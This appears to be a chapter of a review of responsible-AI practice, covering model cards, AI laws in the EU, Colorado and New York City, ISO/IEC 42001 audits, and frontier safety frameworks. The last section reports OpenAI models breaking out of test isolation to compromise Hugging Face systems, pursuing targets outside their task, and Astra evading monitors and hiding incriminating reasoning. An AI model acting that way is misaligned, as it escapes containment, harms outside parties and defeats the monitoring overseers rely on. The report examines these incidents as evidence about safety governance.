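A much larger study from July 2026 suggests that the gaps remain. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The models averaged 19.5% for model-card documentation, which includes evaluation, limitations and ethical considerations. The tool can miss facts written in ordinary prose, so the true figure is probably higher. It found a licence for 73% of the models but a named dataset for only 39%. Owners can choose a licence from a standard list on Hugging Face, which takes very little effort.

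### Forty-two new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model gets a better card. They searched the 5,000 most downloaded models for ones from 2021 or 2022 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 of these models. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after its new card appeared. As a control group, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and did not change those models' pages. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, the method described earlier for comparing two divisions of a company.

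In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the control group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second, downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12% on average, and nearly all of that increase came from the 16 models in the second batch.

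The first batch may have shown no clear effect by chance, because a few unusual models can strongly affect an average of 16 models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect, but this explanation is no better. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group went through the same holiday.

This is better evidence than the observation that models with cards get more downloads, because it includes a comparison group. Without one, the difference in downloads may only show that owners take more trouble over popular models. But Liang and colleagues don't say whether the models that got new cards were chosen at random. If the employee tended to pick models that seemed interesting or easy to describe, those models might have gained users anyway. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

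Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only whether cards attract downloads, and a good card should sometimes put people off. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model that classifies skin conditions, and 100 of them plan to use it on kinds of photographs it can't handle. A new card warns about this, and 80 of them go elsewhere, but the card also attracts 80 people with suitable photographs. Downloads stay at 1,000, although misuse has fallen by 80%. A card that praised the model and gave no warnings might attract 290 extra users, whether or not their photographs were suitable, and match the second batch's 29% increase.

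The experiment therefore tests the selfish reason for writing a card better than it tests the ethical one. To find out whether cards improve decisions, researchers could give developers a task and several models, show the full cards to a random half of the developers, and record how many in each half choose a suitable model.

### Would cheaper cards be better cards?

If developers neglect model cards because writing them is a chore, software might help by reminding them what to include. DocML, the documentation tool mentioned earlier, does this in the program where data scientists write their code. It shows the recommended sections with short explanations and examples, points out empty sections, and links parts of the card to the code they describe.

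Bhat and colleagues gave 16 data scientists a poor model card to improve and randomly assigned half of them to use DocML. Three of the eight with the tool added something about ethics, compared with none of the other eight. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because even if the tool made no difference, all three would have ended up in the same group by chance one time in five. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the last task.

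DocML didn't help people correct mistakes. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, so each group of eight could have made 24 corrections. The group with DocML made nine and the group without it made ten. Bhat and colleagues point out that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just told everyone in both groups about model cards.

Another approach is to have a language model write the card. At 40 minutes per card, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to write detailed cards for the roughly 613,000 models that had none in 2025. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents a system that writes a card from a model's files and any associated research paper, and tests it on 48 popular models that already had long cards written by people.

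A jury of language models rated 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) entirely correct, and most of the others had just one faulty section. Most errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as the wrong dataset size. The system was less reliable at giving advice. It left the caveats section empty in 12 cards, compared with three of the originals. It would probably also do worse on models without papers, its most useful source, and models without cards may often lack papers too.

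Generating model cards automatically saves time, but it can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. It could also make cards less informative, because readers could no longer infer from a well-written limitations section that a person had thought about the model's limitations.

Automation works better when the software also does the measuring. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from tools that recorded emissions while training the model. Without those tools, almost no cards would have had the section. A training tool could also run a standard set of tests for different groups and put the results in the card, if suitable test data existed. That would give users new information, whereas a generated summary mostly makes existing information easier to find.

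### Which part of the aim succeeded

Model cards have helped make it normal to publish a description with a model, at least for the models people use most. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads on Hugging Face. For a developer who wants to know how a model was trained or whether its licence allows commercial use, a card is an improvement on the model's files alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to let readers compare models, but the cards have been less successful at this. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. Language models could help make cards more consistent. A second tool by Toma and colleagues rearranged existing cards into the standard sections and typically lost less than 5% of the information.

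Model cards have mostly failed at their central aim, reporting results for different groups. The 48 human-written cards that Toma and colleagues chose were long and came from popular models, so they should be among the best available. Yet 44 had no results for combinations of factors, such as age and sex. Thirty-four cards had results under the heading for single factors, but a factor can be a camera type or lighting condition as well as a group of people. Someone harmed by a model would rarely find evidence in its card that it works badly for people like them.

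The parts of model cards that succeeded were those that took little effort. Hugging Face could add a heading to every model description at once, and model owners could fill in what they already knew. Reporting how well a model works for older women, however, requires test data that includes enough older women and identifies them, which many development teams don't have.

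## Do laws and certifiable standards turn frameworks into practice?

Lawmakers have borrowed from several voluntary frameworks but have postponed or repealed some of the most demanding duties before anyone had to comply. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023 and gives the best evidence of what a legal duty achieves. Researchers checked 391 employers, found published bias audits from 18, and couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law.

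### How voluntary texts became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a more direct effect on legislation than its principles. Since a revision in 2023, the definition has covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, as did Colorado's 2024 act. Shared wording helps a company that sells the same software in several places. But the definition only determines which systems a law covers, and each legislature still has to decide what the makers of those systems must do.

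The Colorado General Assembly has since moved away from that wording. Its replacement act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output that somebody uses in a decision about a person. This definition could include a simple scoring formula that few people would call AI.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and fairness. The guidelines included a checklist that more than 350 organisations helped to test. When the Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it based the rules for high-risk systems partly on these guidelines. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff and that lenders use to judge creditworthiness.

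The checklist prompted developers to ask whether a person could intervene in what a system did. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and, where appropriate, stop them, and regulators can fine providers that don't. The group's guidelines also called for AI to benefit society and the environment, but the Act leaves that mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

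NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how to carry them out. Some states have since given companies a reason to use it. In September 2023 California's governor told state agencies to build on the framework when writing guidelines for buying generative AI, so companies that wanted to sell to the state had a reason to learn it. Other states made it part of a legal defence.

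To use the defence in Colorado's act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a company facing enforcement had to prove that it had found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with both the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. A certificate would have helped to show compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance with NIST's framework is harder to prove, because the framework has no pass mark and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

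A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 includes a similar defence. The defence can protect a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

No company ever got to use Colorado's version. Legislators delayed the act from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports. The state's attorney general confirmed there would be no enforcement that summer, and a Trump administration order challenging state AI laws added to the uncertainty, according to Lowenstein's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law mentions neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001.

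In *SB 189*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, Rice (2026) reports that the replacement's main cuts are the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the risk management policy and the annual impact assessment. The replacement concentrates on the individual. An employer or lender must tell people that it uses such a tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of a decision against them, and offer a human review to the extent "commercially reasonable".

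The new duties are easier to check in a single case, because a rejected applicant either gets an explanation within 30 days or doesn't. But even a hundred correct explanations wouldn't show that a tool rejects women twice as often as men, which an annual impact assessment might have revealed.

### Waiting for the standards

The AI Act's requirements are broad; a high-risk system, for instance, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for supplying the detail in **harmonised standards**. A provider that follows one of these standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the matching requirement unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

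The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month. The rest are still in development.

By 2025 there were hundreds of responsible AI frameworks, but a provider couldn't have used any of them to get this presumption. People writing principles only have to agree that AI should be accurate, while a standards committee also has to agree on how to check its accuracy. This helps explain why the standards the law needed were the slowest kind of framework to arrive.

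EU legislators responded to the delay by postponing the rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June 2026. The main rules for high-risk AI, due in August 2026, will now apply 16 months later. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws were postponed by a year.

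Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want strict rules object instead that job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection.

| Law | Frameworks it drew on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OECD definition, EU expert group's guidelines | Partly in force; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
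| Colorado's 2024 act | OECD definition, NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Names neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001 | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's AI law | NIST's guidance on generative AI | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impact ratio from US employment guidelines | In force since July 2023 |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

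ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors work in two stages. They first check that the company has the documents the standard requires, such as an AI policy, a risk assessment process and a statement saying which of the standard's suggested controls it applies. Then they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

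Sampling limits what an auditor can find. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and never did the required impact assessment for four of them. An auditor who picks five systems at random has a 57% chance of missing all four ((36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57). A good auditor would look first at the riskiest systems, which should make missing all four less likely.

Even an auditor who checked every record would be judging the company's procedures, not its AI. Suppose two companies make hiring tools. One measures an impact ratio of 0.67 for its tool, discusses it at a management meeting, decides the risk is acceptable under its own criteria and records all of this. The other's tool has a ratio of 0.95, but the company has not written an impact assessment. On these points the auditor would pass the first company and report a problem at the second, although the second has the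 fairer tool.

An audit, unlike a list of principles, can reveal that a company isn't following its own policy. If the policy requires fairness tests that nobody has time to run, an auditor who asks for the last five completed tests will notice, and will check again a year later. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and can limit the certificate to part of its business. Because a certificate may cover a single product or a company with hundreds of models, even an exact count of certificates wouldn't show how many AI systems they cover.

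Certificates also have limited legal value. Colorado no longer offers a defence based on them, and in the EU only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity.

### One hiring tool, three laws

A company usually decides for itself whether any of these laws apply to its software.

Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software counts if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that ranks applicants by a software score (40%), an interview (30%) and a recruiter's reading of their CV (30%) needs an audit, because the software has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it may no longer need one, even though most applicants would end up in much the same order.

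Colorado and California set different thresholds for the decision-making software their rules cover, according to IAPP's comparison. Both states' rules start to apply on 1 January 2027. In Colorado, software is covered if its output is a factor of more than trivial importance that affects the outcome. In California, it must "substantially replace" human decision-making to be covered. Software doesn't meet that test if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

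| Law | Software score has 40% of the weight, more than anything else | Software score has 33%, slightly less than the interview |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered |
| California | Not covered if a recruiter has real control | Not covered if a recruiter has real control |

Colorado's wider test leaves less room for this kind of adjustment, but it has exceptions. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its acceptable use policy forbids such uses. The vendor writes that policy, so it has some control over whether the act covers its chatbot.

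The attorney general can reduce the uncertainty with rules on what counts as a material influence, and businesses are trying to shape those rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the state to narrow a draft presumption about when software has such an influence.

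### What New York's law produced

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

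The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The list also included some companies that the team already knew had published audits, which would tend to raise the number of audits found. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of these had published an audit. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 were using software that the law covers. If all of them were, the rate was 5%. If half were, it was about 10%, and if only those 14 were, it was 100%.

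Wright and colleagues call this **null compliance**. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that its software is outside the law, has hidden the audit somewhere on its website or is breaking the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right, but checking would require knowing how much weight their recruiters gave to the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

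#### Why a bad result may stay private

An employer with a poor audit has a reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. In a companion study, several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

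The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. Both can be true if employers with bad results rarely publish them. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, about 95% of the published audits will show ratios of at least 0.8.

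#### What the published ratios leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the earlier version could no longer check whether the results had improved.

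They also found that many audits lacked demographic data, which can hide a disparity. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, along with 200 people who don't give their sex. The software selects 200 of the men (50%) and 168 of the women (42%), so the audit would show a ratio of 0.84 between the women's rate and the men's. If the other 200 applicants were all women and the software selected 40 of them, the rate for women would be 208 out of 600, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69.

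The required metric also may not match how an employer uses the tool. When software gives each applicant a score, the audit compares the share of each group who score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

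The law also leaves much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is particularly difficult because most employers lease these tools from vendors, whom the law doesn't regulate.

#### What the city's enforcers missed

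The state comptroller's December 2025 audit suggests that the city agency rarely found problems even in the audits that employers had published. According to DLA Piper, the agency reviewed 32 of them and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency also relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency.

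The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including using interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could show how much weight recruiters give to a score, which would resolve some cases of null compliance.

Local Law 144 did change some behaviour. Dozens of public audits probably wouldn't exist without it, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for New York jobs to comply. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly its recruiters choose people without the software. Nobody has measured whether hiring discrimination fell, and null compliance would make that hard to do.

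### When governments assess their own systems

Public bodies can less easily argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. Since 2020 Canada's federal departments have had to complete an **Algorithmic Impact Assessment** before they use software to make or support certain decisions about people. This questionnaire assigns a system to one of four levels by its possible impact, and departments publish the results. Higher levels bring more duties, such as outside review, and the top two require a human to make the final decision.

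Precautions can also lower the score. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as consulting other specialists and testing for bias, the risk score falls by 15%. This moves a system with 55% of the maximum score from Level III, which runs from 51% to 75%, down to Level II, where software can make the decision alone. The reduction makes sense if the precautions work, but the points depend on the department's own answers.

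The UK has concentrated on disclosure. Its **Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard** is a template for public bodies to describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and how staff use its output. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but a committee of MPs counted only 33 in January 2025. As in New York, a missing record could mean that a department had no such tool or that it hadn't reported one.

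A separate law, Local Law 35, requires New York City agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they use. The city says its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. The state comptroller has since criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State New York (2026). A longer list could mean that agencies are using more algorithms, disclosing more of them, or both.

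Reviews seem to have more effect when a system can't go ahead without approval. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI projects in a large public school system, where staff needed authorisation before a wider rollout. One project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those who may need help. Internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening methods, a plan for referring children to specialists and safeguards against stigmatising them. The project remained a limited pilot.

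Two projects are too few to show how often this happens, and all three researchers work for an education ministry's AI centre. They also use the cases to propose a new framework. But the reviewers did affect where the software was used, and few studies of responsible AI frameworks have shown such an effect.

### Does the prospect of a law change spending?

A law might affect companies before it applies to them. In 2019 the economist Yong Suk Lee and colleagues ran a survey experiment with more than a thousand US managers, some of whom read about possible AI regulation. Those managers gave more importance to safety and ethical issues and said they would spend more on AI strategy, but also that they would adopt less AI and spend less on buying it and training staff to use it.

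The researchers assigned the information at random, so it probably caused the difference in the answers. But managers can say in a survey that they would spend more and then not do it, and an "AI strategy" budget could pay for lawyers or unused reports as well as fairness tests. Still, the result fits the experience of the ethics staff described earlier, who made more progress on concerns they could present as legal risks.

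New York shows that this may achieve little once a law is in force and companies can decide for themselves whether it covers them. The two findings are compatible, because an expected law can help a compliance team get a budget, while the law's wording and enforcement influence whether the team spends it on better systems or on documents. If expectations matter this much, the EU's delay may also hinder compliance, because a company that had set money aside for August 2026 could reasonably spend it on something else.

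Colorado will be the next test. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the new act in its first budget year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that such a statement isn't binding, and wants the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules are published.

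Until 2030, a company that gets a notice of violation will usually have 60 days to correct the violation before the state can take action. Some companies may therefore wait for a notice before they do anything, although the attorney general can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations. The act also requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, so there may be only two reports.

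## Do frontier AI companies follow the safety frameworks they publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added costly safeguards after a model approached a danger threshold in their policies, so these frameworks can affect what a company builds and releases. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Outside scores of companies have mostly measured what the companies disclose, which is only loosely related to whether they follow their frameworks.

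### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A **frontier safety framework** is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its strongest models for and what it does if it finds them. Most use if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of the areas it covers, which are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

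OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal the model or the model could do damage during a test.

As with the WMDP questions, a model that refuses to answer may still have dangerous knowledge, so testers try to find out what it could do if somebody bypassed its refusals.

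Few of these policies deal with fairness, although Nvidia's and Cohere's mention discrimination. OpenAI also writes more about safety than ethics in general. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found that only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website used the word "ethics" or a variant, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone.

### From one company's policy to state law

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

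By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

METR compared the 12 published policies on nine elements.

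| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 |

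All 12 companies explained how they would revise their policies, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The six policies with all nine elements were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These counts cover only what companies wrote, and the wording can be loose. For example, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which would be hard to violate.

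California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has since required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they set and assess their thresholds. A company that breaks its published framework can therefore also break the law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so they always have a further threshold to test for.

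Neither text sets the thresholds for the company. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the two sets of rules and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a similar compliance document. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may therefore fall outside SB 53's duty to comply, though a court would have to decide that.

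Legal rules can also lead a company to return to a subject it has dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", a closely related subject.

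### Anthropic's policy, step by step

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work
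- AI that automates research

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that may have reached the research threshold.

1. Staff decide whether it has. One test is whether the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.
2. They write a Risk Report on the company's models, covering test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, not with each release, but it must publish a separate analysis for a release that is significantly more capable than earlier models.
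3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it.
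4. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions. If a model has passed the research threshold and the redactions hide something important, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The trust can request a review in other cases.

Whether a model passes the speed test depends on how doubling is defined. In Anthropic's example, AI development normally advances ninefold a year, because computing power and efficiency each triple. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without help from AI, and that help brought it back to ninefold, AI would be responsible for half the progress, because 3 × 3 = 9. But the model wouldn't pass the test, because progress would still be ninefold a year.

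Anthropic settled this point in the July revision. It reasons that a steady overall rate could well continue as before, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. It also says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Reaching the research threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its rivals are doing.

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model | What Anthropic has promised |
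|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with one has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival has one and its safety measures are weak or unknown | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

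The policy has changed most in the third situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did.

About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its safety framework. Like an auditor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the firm will not judge whether the company's decisions were sound.

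### Cases where a threshold led to safeguards

Anthropic's clearest example of following its safety framework is from May 2025, when it activated a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). To meet that standard, the company developed classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the framework made it build stronger safeguards, and that some other companies have since added similar classifiers. It also says it applied safeguards when it wasn't sure that a model had passed a threshold.

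This is Anthropic's own account, and a company worried about bioweapons might have built classifiers without a written policy. But a policy that required classifiers before launch would have given the staff who wanted them a stronger argument than most of the ethics workers in earlier interviews had.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is better documented, because the company published updates as it went. But it is harder to interpret, because an accident happened at about the same time. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

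| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks | The incident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back | New security requirements were in place |
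| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | More test results |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

The change on 7 August is the best evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating and listed the work it was pausing as a result. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended this monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools because of the possible rating. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

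The two-week pause is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties it to the Hugging Face incident, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have paused with or without a framework.

Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might qualify for it. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cybersecurity work stayed limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would also block some legitimate efforts by defenders to fix vulnerabilities.

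OpenAI's own tests support its claim that the safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol pursued those targets in 56% of trials that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

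But monitoring, one of the main safeguards, also became less reliable. It depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that pushed the model to hide, and has evidence that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the remaining protection was enough.

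The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the strictest rules for development hadn't applied to the models that escaped. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company's monitoring wasn't running on the model involved because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A threshold doesn't protect people if a model can do serious harm before reaching it, or if the company misjudges the model. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

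A framework also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Nine versions in under three years

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anthropic has always called the policy a living document, and some of its reasons for changing it are persuasive. The first version required a full round of testing every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule pushed teams to test often instead of testing well, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to up to six months.

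Biological risk turned out to be harder to assess than Anthropic's original policy assumed. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out the work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

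The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company gave two main reasons. The first was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The second was that some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

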